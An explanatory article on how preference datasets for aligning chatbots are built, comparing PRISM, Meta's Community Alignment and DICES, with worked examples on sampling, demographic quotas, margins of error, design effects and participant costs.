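# Designing deliberately diverse preference datasets for AI: PRISM, Meta's Community Alignment and similar collections

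## What a preference dataset is and what PRISM and Community Alignment contain

A preference dataset records which AI responses people preferred, or how they rated them. AI companies use these datasets to train and test chatbots. The language model inside a chatbot first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. This gives it a good deal of knowledge but doesn't particularly incline it to answer questions in ways people find helpful or acceptable. Human judgements of its answers help train it to do so, and are among the main tools of alignment, which means steering an AI system's behaviour towards a set of preferences or values.

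The people who give these judgements therefore have some influence over how a chatbot talks to everyone else, and very few people gave them for the early datasets. Researchers built two public collections to include more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the answers of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, which a team led from the University of Oxford gathered at the end of 2023. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 judgements that Meta gathered from 3,603 participants in five countries during 2025.

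### How judgements become training

In a comparison, someone writes a prompt, one or more language models generate candidate responses, and a participant picks the best one or rates each of them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response offers comfort through faith, and another offers the secular advice that healing takes time. The participant's choice is a small piece of evidence about what that person wants from a chatbot.

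Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Training adjusts this network until the responses participants chose score higher than those they rejected. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

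Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, training raises the probability that the chatbot assigns to the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training also compares the chatbot with a frozen copy of the original to keep it from drifting too far.

Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for disagreement between people. Suppose 100 people judge the two condolences, and 60 choose the secular one and 40 the religious one. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of the secular response. A standard reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the reader, so it applies the same difference to everybody. Training on its scores therefore pushes the chatbot towards secular condolences for the 40 as well. If the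 participants had come from a group in which hardly anyone was religious, the data would not have shown the preference for the religious condolence even as a minority view.

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. A developer might personalise the system to each user, aggregate people's preferences with a voting rule, or have the system show several views in one answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that all of these require first learning how people's preferences differ. A dataset for this needs participants who disagree, candidate responses that differ in ways they disagree about, and a record of who made each judgement. HH, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, but doesn't record which participant made each one.

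### The early pools of participants

HH is also an example of how few people produced the early data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022), which describes the dataset, reports that 115 participants gave feedback, but 28 of them gave more than 80% of it. According to Kirk and colleagues, who compiled the demographics of several such pools, all 28 lived in the United States, about two thirds were white and none was older than 54.

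Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 40 people for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Only 19 answered the demographic survey, so the figures are rough, with each respondent accounting for about five percentage points. Of these respondents, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States, but the group was narrow in age and education. Almost three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Larger pools could also be narrow. The 533 people whose demographics Glaese and colleagues reported in 2022 all lived in the United Kingdom.

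The instructions could narrow the data further. As Kirk and colleagues note, participants often follow a technology company's specification of a good response, in which case their "preferences" are partly the company's. This research dates from 2020 to 2022 and does not describe the pools that companies use today. The PRISM alignment project's team says it collected its own data because a limited set of voices was steering models with hundreds of millions of users. Bertie Vidgen, one of PRISM's senior authors, told the Oxford Internet Institute that people should ask whom a model is aligned to, rather than whether it is aligned.

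### One session in PRISM

A PRISM participant signs up through Prolific, an online panel of people who do paid surveys and tasks. The session takes about 70 minutes, pays £9 an hour, and begins with a survey. The participant reports age, religion, education and other personal details, along with any experience with chatbots, and then describes in a few sentences the values that matter most to them in life. Next, they write instructions for how an imaginary AI system should always behave. Finally, they use sliders to rate how important it is that an AI system be factual, creative, safe and so on. These answers are stated preferences, which are what people say they want before they see any particular response.

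Each participant then has six conversations. Two can be about anything, two should touch on the participant's values, and two should address something controversial in their community or country. In a controversial conversation, a participant might type "Does God exist?", as seven religious and seven irreligious people in PRISM did in nearly the same words. Up to four models from a pool of 21 respond. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, but responses averaged 89. The participant rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it.

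From the second turn on, only the model rated highest in the first turn responds. It gives two responses to each message, and the participant rates both. Conversations last 3.4 turns on average. Afterwards the participant uses more sliders to rate the favoured model's performance and give reasons for favouring it, then writes a short comment on the whole conversation. The ratings of actual responses show contextual preferences, which researchers can compare with the preferences the same person stated in the survey.

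### One session in Community Alignment

A company that supplies data labellers recruited Meta's participants and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Each participant first completed ten practice tasks. The instructions were to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

In Community Alignment, a participant in Brazil reads instructions in English but has the conversation in Portuguese. It opens with a prompt that Meta's team prepared in advance, such as a request for help with a company culture statement for a chain of luxury hair salons. The participant then sees four responses from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model generated three of them together, under an instruction to represent diverse values (a simple form of negatively correlated sampling), and the fourth is its ordinary response. The participant picks one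 and often explains the choice in a sentence or two of English.

The participant then writes a follow-up message, and the model produces four new responses, this time all together. A conversation runs for two to four turns. After several prepared openings, the participant starts conversations with their own prompts. The median participant completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, against 6 and 19 in PRISM, and the most active completed 249 conversations.

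| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of collection | 22 November to 22 December 2023 | 10 April to 5 May and 19 September to 7 October 2025 |
| Participants | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | India (1,192), Brazil (703), United States (672), Italy (531), France (505) |
| Languages | 99% of texts in English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi; 66% of comparisons not in English |
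| Source of prompts | Participants | Prepared prompts open 69% of conversations; participants write all others |
| Source of candidate responses | Opening turn: up to four of 21 models; later turns: two responses from the favoured model | One model; responses generated together to differ in values, plus one ordinary response in the opening turn |
| Form of judgement | Slider rating of every response | Choice of one response from four; written reason for 44% of comparisons |
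| Overlap between participants | One participant per prompt | At least ten participants on each of 2,582 prompts |
| Survey data | Demographics, use of AI, stated preferences, own values, instructions for an ideal AI | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, country, political orientation |

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries but are unevenly spread among them. Residents of the United States and the United Kingdom make up 48% of the participants, because the researchers wanted a sample in each that matched the census, while many other countries of birth have only one participant. Community Alignment covers far fewer countries, but its smallest national group has 505 people.

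The datasets also suit different questions. In Community Alignment, many people judged the same responses to the same prompt, so a researcher can see directly how preferences differ within a group. This is rarely possible with PRISM. For example, fourteen people asked about God, but the responses they received came from varying sets of models. PRISM does hold much more information about each person, including what that person wanted from an AI system before the first conversation.

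### Counting comparisons

Zhang and colleagues list 27,172 comparisons for PRISM in their side-by-side table of datasets. Kirk and colleagues call these "interactions", each made up of one participant message and all the responses to it. They also report the number of rated responses, which is 68,371.

The two figures are consistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each with one opening turn, which leaves 19,161 later turns. With two responses each, the later turns account for about 38,300 ratings. The remaining 30,000 or so ratings come from the opening turns, which average 3.75 responses each. The average is below four because the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds.

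PRISM's figure of 68,371 counts ratings of single responses, while Community Alignment's 233,319 counts choices among four responses. Community Alignment has 8.6 times as many comparisons as PRISM and nearly 14 times as many responses that participants saw and judged, although its participants did not separately judge the three responses they passed over.

DPO needs pairs of responses, so the datasets can also be counted in pairs. In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues turned each choice among four responses into three pairs by matching the chosen response with each of the others. Community Alignment would yield about 700,000 pairs this way. In PRISM, an opening turn with four different slider ratings yields six pairs, because the ratings also rank the losing responses, and each later turn yields one. PRISM could therefore supply at most about 67,000 pairs. The comparisons in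 HH are already pairs. Large totals are weak evidence of diversity, because three pairs from one choice reflect a single decision, and all 700,000 would come from 3,603 people.

Some totals cited for Community Alignment are smaller because they come from versions of the paper from the summer of 2025, before Meta collected a second wave of data to reach groups under-represented in the first.

### The order of decisions

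A team planning such a dataset starts with the goal, because mirroring a population and covering its range of views require different participants. It then splits the budget between recruiting more people and collecting more answers from each person, recruits participants, and checks who is missing. Next it designs the survey and the categories participants use to describe themselves, then chooses the prompts, how to generate candidate responses, and how participants will judge them. It has to settle quality checks, pay, consent and release terms before the first participant starts. Only tests on the finished data can show whether the earlier choices served the goal.

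## Choosing the goal: matching a population or covering its range of views

A team that wants "diverse" preference data may want a representative sample, in which views are about as common as they are in some larger population, so that the sample's overall preference is a fair estimate of the population's. Or it may want range, with rare views appearing often enough for a model to learn them. These goals conflict because a representative sample contains very few people with rare views. If 1% of a population holds a view, a random sample of 300 people will include about three who hold it, and has a 5% chance of including none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

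### An invented country

In a hypothetical country with a mainland, a coast and some islands, a developer can afford 300 participants and wants to know how a chatbot should reply when a student asks whether to leave university to help in the family shop. Response A advises putting the family first, and response B advises finishing the degree.

| Community | Share of population | Prefer response A | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
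|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland | 90% | 40% | 270 | 100 |
| Coast | 8% | 80% | 24 | 100 |
| Islands | 2% | 90% | 6 | 100 |

Suppose the developer wants to aggregate, giving the whole country whichever response more people prefer. Across the population 44% prefer A, so the developer should choose B. The proportional sample will give roughly this figure. Without weighting, the equal sample puts A at 70%, and the developer would choose the wrong response. Weighting can correct this by counting each mainlander for more and each islander for less, but the estimate is less precise than the proportional sample's. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.8, because only 100 people represent 90% of the country.

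The equal sample is much better for comparing the communities. The proportional sample has six islanders, so each one moves the islands' figure by 17 points. The equal sample has 100 islanders, which gives a standard error of three points.

Personalisation needs a different sample again. A developer who wants to adapt the chatbot to each user needs examples of every kind of preference users may have, however rare. Suppose that one person in 100, in every community, wants the chatbot to ask questions and never give advice. Either sample would include about three of these people, and recruiting more islanders wouldn't help because the preference is no more common among them. The team would have to put a few screening questions to a larger group and invite the people with unusual answers. Finding 30 people who want no advice would mean screening about 3,000.

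A sample is representative only for the traits that the team matched. Zhang and colleagues call parts of Community Alignment "balanced" rather than "representative" because they matched those parts to their targets only on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM pursued both goals. It matched samples of about 300 people each to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom, and its quotas elsewhere aimed at similar numbers from each region. The census-matched samples can support estimates for those two countries, with some caution. The full set of 1,500 people matches no actual population, so an average over all of them is hard to interpret.

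### Who picks the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much it matters who gives the feedback. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback and measured how well it served everyone else. They used a less demanding substitute, in which a group of participants picks its favourite from the 21 existing models and the whole population has to use that model.

The researchers drew these groups from the US sample in seven ways. Four schemes took 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole sample. The other three took 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each group's choice was the model with the highest average rating in opening turns. The researchers then measured that model's value, which they call welfare, to everyone in the US sample and separately to people who were not male, not white or under 45. They measured welfare in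 two ways, by the model's average rating and by how often people who saw its response rated it highest. They repeated the random draws to get a distribution of outcomes for each scheme. One scheme beats another outright if, for every level of welfare, it is at least as likely as the other to reach that level. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served people badly, partly because each participant saw only some of the models. In a random group of ten PRISM participants, about six have rated any given model, compared with 63 in a group of 100. Groups from a single demographic tended to choose models that served outsiders worse, and the models chosen by 100 men served the US sample as a whole worse than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the full sample.

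Judged by the welfare of the whole US sample, 100 white participants appeared to choose better than a representative group of 100, but their choices left non-white people worse off. An average can hide this kind of loss. If a model raises ratings by five points among 60% of a population and lowers them by six among the other 40%, the average still rises by 0.6. A group with similar tastes may also settle on the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed group of the same size, though the result could be due to chance. Either way, a team that aggregates preferences should report welfare for each group as well as the average.

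In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it, usually alongside three others. Random picking would give about 25%, so it was a clear favourite, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time. Its share could only have been lower against all 20 rivals at once. Better sampling can't remove this limit, because it comes from giving everybody the same model.

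The results were similar for the UK sample and when the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates. But the samples are small, and matching on a few traits doesn't make them representative on others, so some of the differences between groups could be noise. Participants also chose their own topics, so if a group of men picked a different model, the experiment can't show whether this was because men like different responses or because they asked about different things.

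### What 15,000 people preferred

PRISM's largest national samples contain only a few hundred people. To measure more reliably how preferences vary within and between countries, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey before they built Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

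The team first ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country on Remesh, a platform where participants can write their own answers and vote on other people's. The results helped the team choose which differences in values to test. Two dimensions stood out, both of which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

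The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each came with four responses. The researchers hand-picked three, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary response of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen prompts in a language of their country and picked one response to each. About 70% of the prompts concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest gender roles or individualism versus collectivism.

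The researchers scored each participant by averaging their choices, counting a secular-rational choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. They scored self-expression versus survival the same way. In every country the scores clustered around the middle but spread widely, with a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. The five countries' distributions looked much alike, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. The 21 language models that answered the same prompts varied far less than the participants did.

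The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama response, which affects both findings. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An average American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so only five or six choices remain after the exclusion, or about three per dimension. With so few choices, even people who picked at random would have scores spread widely around the middle. The survey establishes that people in the same country prefer different responses, but it is weaker evidence that each person consistently prefers one kind of value.

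The exclusion also removes a difference between countries. The Llama response usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, and Americans picked it far more often than Indians did. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so people may have picked it for its style, but the countries were less alike than they appear in the main analysis. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

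Countries differ much more when researchers ask people about their values directly. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, took the survey answers of 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple statistical model to guess each person's country. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with the finding on everyday prompts, because the model could use every answer a person gave, while Zhang and colleagues compared averages on two dimensions, and only India and Brazil appear in both studies. The questions also differed. The World Values Survey asks about matters such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, while Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results looked alike across countries because productivity tips and travel plans are not very political. Adding countries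 may therefore widen the range of views in a dataset about religion or family law much more than in one about everyday tasks.

### How well demographics predict views

A census-matched sample uses traits such as age, gender and ethnicity as proxies for people's views. If these traits predict views poorly, a sample can match the census exactly and still miss much of what people disagree about.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US participants of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, then added the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying number, or both. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved the predictions a little and the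 identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than the number alone. For people who were not in the training data, demographics added almost nothing.

The small improvement for people the model had seen in training was misleading because it came mainly from participants whose combination of traits was unique in the data. A description such as "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" therefore identified a single person. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had learned how particular individuals rate texts but very little about how groups rate them.

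Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had a language model write a short description of a person's values based on some of that person's ratings, then compared how much this value profile and demographics each improved predictions of the person's other ratings. Demographics gave a small and generally insignificant improvement, except on a set of US opinion questions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Value profiles did better than demographics on every other dataset that allowed the comparison, and on the larger datasets they kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings they were inferred from.

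The researchers also sorted people into groups by value profile. On the opinion questions, the groups largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives. On a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, the groups cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language. Censuses don't record that trait, so census quotas wouldn't guarantee a mixture of tolerant and sensitive people. PRISM was one of the six datasets, but only about 8,000 of its judgements were suitable, and the results were too noisy to reveal much about chatbot preferences.

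*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation more directly by bringing back 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned a separate representation of each participant. Participants preferred these two to the others, an ordinary model and one given a written description of the participant, but the individual model was only marginally better than the pooled one. Adding a summary of the person's preferences to a description of their demographics made little difference. Perhaps most people share much of what they like in a chatbot. Alternatively, PRISM may contain too few judgements per person, or too little contrast between responses, for a model to learn how individuals' preferences differ.

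By contrast, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in what people saw as harmful. For *Whose View of Safety?*, they had a large, demographically varied pool of participants judge the safety of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts, with many people judging each one. Based on these differences, they call demographics a "crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints" in this area.

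Both kinds of result can be true, because predicting an individual's view is harder than detecting a difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another find an image harmful. Knowing a person's group lets you guess their view correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a survey of 100 people from each group would probably detect the 20-point gap, which is nearly three standard errors. Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is the ecological fallacy, which *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) warns against in its review of earlier work.

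The influence of demographics also depends on the material being labelled. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), participants labelled tweets as sexist or not, and differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in the labels, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Participants from Africa nevertheless had only 0.06 times the odds of the comparison group of calling a tweet sexist. A large effect in a small group adds little to the total variance, and people disagree little about clear-cut tweets. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the strongest demographic effects where the content concerns the trait itself, as when LGBTQ participants judge homophobic text.

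On this evidence, recruiting by demographics is a poor way to capture the range of views on everyday requests, but it works better for politics and for content that targets particular groups. A team that wants a wide range of views should ask people about their views and recruit based on the answers. For political prompts, political orientation is an obvious thing to ask about. Community Alignment recorded it, but Meta didn't use it to balance the sample.

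### Reasons to include groups anyway

The strongest reply is that demographic inclusion has purposes other than predicting preferences. If a chatbot insults or misinforms a group, it harms that group's members whether or not their average preferences differ from other people's. They may also recognise harms that outsiders overlook. To find out whether a model serves one group worse, a developer needs to know who belongs to that group and have enough of them to measure. Sorensen and colleagues accept this reason for collecting demographics, despite their doubts about using them to represent individuals. Without data on ethnicity, the white participants' choice in PRISM's welfare experiment would have looked like an improvement for everyone.

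Another argument concerns legitimacy. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as a matter of justice, valuable in itself, because people affected by a technology should have some say in it. On this view, a community with no participants has a fair complaint even if the developer could have predicted all its answers. By contrast, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups based on traits such as age or country of birth, because people can to some extent choose their values but can't choose those traits.

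The legitimacy argument supports inclusion but doesn't show that inclusion is enough. The six islanders in the invented country's proportional sample have taken part, but they will still be outvoted under simple majority rule. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation in PRISM is "thin" because the people who give feedback do not typically share in the profits. They add that effective participation requires being heard as well as asked.

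A team that plans ahead can pursue several of these aims in one dataset. It could recruit a core sample that is proportional to the population, add people from groups that are small or especially exposed to harm until there are enough to analyse separately, and use a screening survey to find people with unusual views. It should record why it recruited each person, so that anyone estimating the population's preferences can use the core sample alone or give the added people less weight, while a developer working on personalisation can use everybody.

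## Setting the size: budget, people per group and answers per person

A team can spend a fixed budget on recruiting more people, asking each person for more answers, or having more people judge the same responses. The smallest group the team wants to report on separately usually determines how many people to recruit, so the team has to choose that group before working out the cost.

### What participants cost

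Kirk and colleagues put the pay for PRISM's participants at £14,850, or £9.90 for each of 1,500 people, which assumes a 66-minute session at £9 an hour. At the 70-minute average they report elsewhere, the total would be £15,750. At the lower total, each comparison cost about 55p, including pay for the time participants spent on the survey.

The estimate leaves out Prolific's fees, the interface, access to 21 models, and the researchers' time. Grants and donations covered some of these costs. Meta gave the project a grant connected to Dynabench, the platform that hosted the conversations. Microsoft supplied computing, and six organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, provided research access or credits. A team without such support would need to budget much more than the pay figure.

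The budget should also allow for accidents. Two cyberattacks interrupted PRISM's sessions, and Prolific gave some participants' places to other people before the original participants came back to finish. The researchers paid everyone, so the British and American samples grew from a planned 600 people to 727. At £9.90 each, the extra 127 cost about £1,260.

Meta does not appear to have published the total cost of Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues give hourly rates of $28 to $90 but not the number of hours. If each comparison took three minutes, including any time spent writing messages and explanations, 233,319 comparisons would take about 11,700 hours and cost between $330,000 and $1.05 million in pay. This is only a rough estimate, because the three minutes are a guess based on PRISM's pace of just under four minutes per comparison with the survey included. It also excludes the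 practice tasks and the labelling company's charges.

### How many people in each group

If each person answers a survey question once, the standard error of the measured share who agree is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia. When about half of a group that size agrees with a statement, the margin is about 13 percentage points either way, so a true share of 50% could easily be measured as 40% or 60%. The 60 participants were born in 15 countries and territories, with at most nine people from any one of them. For a group of nine, the same calculation gives a margin of roughly 33 points.

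Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. A margin of five percentage points takes 384 people, and three points takes 1,067. The smallest national group in Community Alignment, the 505 French participants, has a margin of 4.4 points.

Comparing two groups takes more people, because both estimates contain error. For shares near 50%, the number needed in each group is approximately

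n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d²

where d is the difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that if the difference really is d, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. A 10-point difference requires about 392 people in each group, and a 5-point difference about 1,568. If every person did a full PRISM session at £9.90, the first comparison would cost about £7,800 and the second about £31,000, which is twice what all of PRISM's participants earned.

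When two groups differ in size, the smaller one limits how small a difference between them can be detected. With 338 participants born in the United States and 60 born in Asia, PRISM has 80% power only for differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Recruiting a million more participants born in the United States would lower that threshold only to 18 points.

Comparing more groups also raises the number of people needed in each. Five countries form ten pairs, and testing all ten at the 5% level carries a good chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten. Each country then needs about 666 people, instead of 392, to detect a 10-point difference.

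These figures cover only the error due to chance, and they assume that the team picks people at random. Online panels and labelling companies don't provide random samples. If people who never sign up for paid tasks have different preferences from those who do, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

### Crossing age, gender and ethnicity

A sample large enough to compare men and women, or young and old people, may be far too small to compare combinations of traits. Six age bands, two genders and four ethnic groups make 48 combinations. A sample of 300 averages about six people in each, and the rare combinations have almost nobody. Kirk and colleagues calculated that matching 300 people to census proportions would require 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. They also found no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to fill a gap.

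Enlarging a proportional sample is impractical for groups this small. If a demographic combination averages 0.83 people per 300, the sample would need about 142,000 people to include 392 from that group. A team that wants enough young Black women in its sample has to recruit them directly.

The team could instead use broader categories, but these may hide what it wanted to find. In PRISM, 94% of participants born in the Middle East were born in Israel, so the regional average mostly reflects one country. A multilevel model is another option. It estimates the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the whole sample and makes the estimate for each small group less noisy by pulling it towards what those effects would predict. However, if young Black women have preferences that their age, gender and ethnicity wouldn't separately predict, the model will tend to miss this when the sample includes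 only a few of them.

### More people or more answers from each person

Answers from the same person tend to be alike. Someone who prefers a religious condolence in one conversation will probably prefer similar responses in others, so a second answer from that person adds less information about the population than an answer from someone new.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. When r is 0, one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and when r is 1, each person always answers the same way, so further questions add no information. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

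Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per participant. With an illustrative r of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 64 × 0.1 = 7.4, so its 233,319 comparisons provide about as much information as 31,500 independent ones. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r, for PRISM, and for the 28 people who gave at least 80% of the feedback behind Anthropic's HH dataset.

| | People | Comparisons | Per person | Equivalent if r = 0.02 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
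|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 102,000 | 31,500 | 11,600 |
| PRISM | 1,396 | 27,172 | 19 | 19,800 | 9,500 | 4,200 |
| HH, main contributors | 28 | 135,000 | 4,800 | 1,400 | 280 | 93 |

If r is 0.1, Community Alignment has 8.6 times as many comparisons as PRISM but only 3.3 times as much information about average preferences. The equivalent number of independent answers can't exceed the number of people divided by r, however many answers each person gives. For the 28 main contributors to HH, that limit is 280, and they had practically reached it.

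The formula assumes everyone answers equally often. Community Alignment's most active participants gave far more answers than the typical one, so the real loss is somewhat larger. The value of r also depends on the question. It may be substantial for religious tone and close to zero for whether a recipe makes sense, because people mostly agree about recipes. When r is close to zero, each comparison on a new prompt counts almost fully, which is one reason a small group can still teach a model to be generally helpful. A team can estimate r in a pilot by asking a few dozen people roughly ten questions each.

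Repeated answers help small groups. The 13-point margin for PRISM's Asian-born participants applies to a question that each answered once. If all 60 made 19 comparisons each, the margin on a tendency measured across those comparisons would be about five points with r at 0.1, or seven with r at 0.3. One comparison from each of 1,140 different people would give a margin of three points.

New people cost more than extra answers, though, because each one needs recruiting, training and a survey. If a new person costs c before giving any answers, and each answer costs a, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from asking each person for

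m = √((c/a) × (1 − r)/r)

answers. The ten practice tasks for Meta's participants amount to about 26 comparisons' worth of work, at the usual length of a conversation. Taking that as the only fixed cost, and r as 0.1, the best number is about 15 comparisons per person. Compared with 65 per person, this would yield almost 60% more information about average preferences for the same money. If r were 0.02, the best number would be about 36.

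### When many answers per person are worth buying

Meta had a good reason to ask each person for more answers. Zhang and colleagues wanted the dataset to support personalisation, which requires estimating each individual's preferences. Other people's answers can improve those estimates only to the extent that their tastes are similar.

If a person chooses the more traditional response about half the time, the margin of error on that share is about 22 points after 19 comparisons, so a researcher can hardly tell a moderate traditionalist from someone with no leaning. After 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the margin is 12 points. The researcher also has to hold back some of each person's answers to test predictions, which leaves fewer to learn from. For studying individual preferences, Zhang and colleagues released balanced subsets that include only people with at least ten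 conversations. These contain 1,850 people, compared with 2,215 in the subsets without that requirement.

Collecting several answers from each person is also an efficient way to compare models or styles of response. Some people rate everything generously, so if one group rates model A and another rates model B, the difference in ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups. When the same people rate both models, each person's generosity cancels out.

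### Why 100 people gave unstable rankings

The number of options also affects how many people a study needs. Kirk and colleagues tested this by ranking PRISM's 21 models using different numbers of participants. They used the opening turns from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. For every pair of responses to a prompt, the higher-rated model won, or the two tied if their ratings were close. They then scored each model by the share of time a random walk between models would spend on it, where each step tends to lead to a model that beats the current one.

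The researchers then drew 100 participants at random and recalculated the scores, repeating this 1,000 times. The scores varied so much between draws that the top ten models looked about equally popular. With smaller samples, almost any model could rank near the top, depending on who was drawn.

A ranking based on 100 people is imprecise mostly because each pair of models is compared so few times. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, and 100 people produced about 2,835 comparisons, or about 14 per pair. A win rate based on 14 comparisons has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. With all 1,246 participants, there were 168 comparisons per pair and the margin fell to about eight points. Even then, only the top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable. The order in the middle depended on choices such as how close two ratings had to be to count as a tie.

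So 100 people are too few to rank 21 models in this way, but they might be enough for five. Five models form only ten pairs, so the same 2,835 contests would provide about 284 per pair. A team comparing many models should plan for the number of contests per pair, because even a large total can leave few for each.

### Many people judging the same conversations

In PRISM, participants spent nearly all their time on conversations that nobody else judged, whereas in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Participants answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last response, such as whether it contained harmful content, bias or misinformation, and the researchers counted a person's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes".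 They removed 19 people for poor-quality work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation, compared with the usual three to five for this kind of task. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 verdicts each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

DICES and PRISM required similar amounts of labour. DICES participants took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that rate, all 350 conversations would take one person almost 12 hours and the whole group about 1,400 hours in total. PRISM's 1,500 sessions took about 1,750 hours and produced 8,011 conversations.

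DICES gains a fairly precise measure of disagreement about each conversation. Suppose 40% of the population would find a response unsafe. In a panel of five people, a majority would still call it unsafe 32% of the time, by chance. With 104 people this would happen about 2% of the time, and the team would also learn that opinion was divided. With so many verdicts, researchers can also repeatedly draw small panels from the data and see how often they would have reached a different result.

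High replication also makes groups easier to compare, because everyone in the main DICES sample judged the same material instead of choosing their own topics. To allow such comparisons, Aroyo and colleagues sought 120 people, ten in each of 12 groups formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories. This avoids the nearly empty groups that a proportional sample can produce, but with ten people the margin of error on any one conversation is still about 31 percentage points. Even for all 22 Latino participants together, it is 21 points.

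Safety specialists had also labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the panel's majority verdict in 34% of cases. The experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe in 30% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A panel of five could easily have produced many such differences by chance, but with 104 people most of them probably reflect a real difference in standards.

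The drawback is a narrow range of material. The two parts together contain 1,340 conversations, all chosen from attempts to provoke one chatbot, so they can't show how people judge everyday requests. Aroyo and colleagues concede that this number is small and that more conversations might reveal other patterns of disagreement. The total of over 2.5 million ratings makes the dataset seem larger than it is, because it counts each safety question separately and comes from fewer than 300 people.

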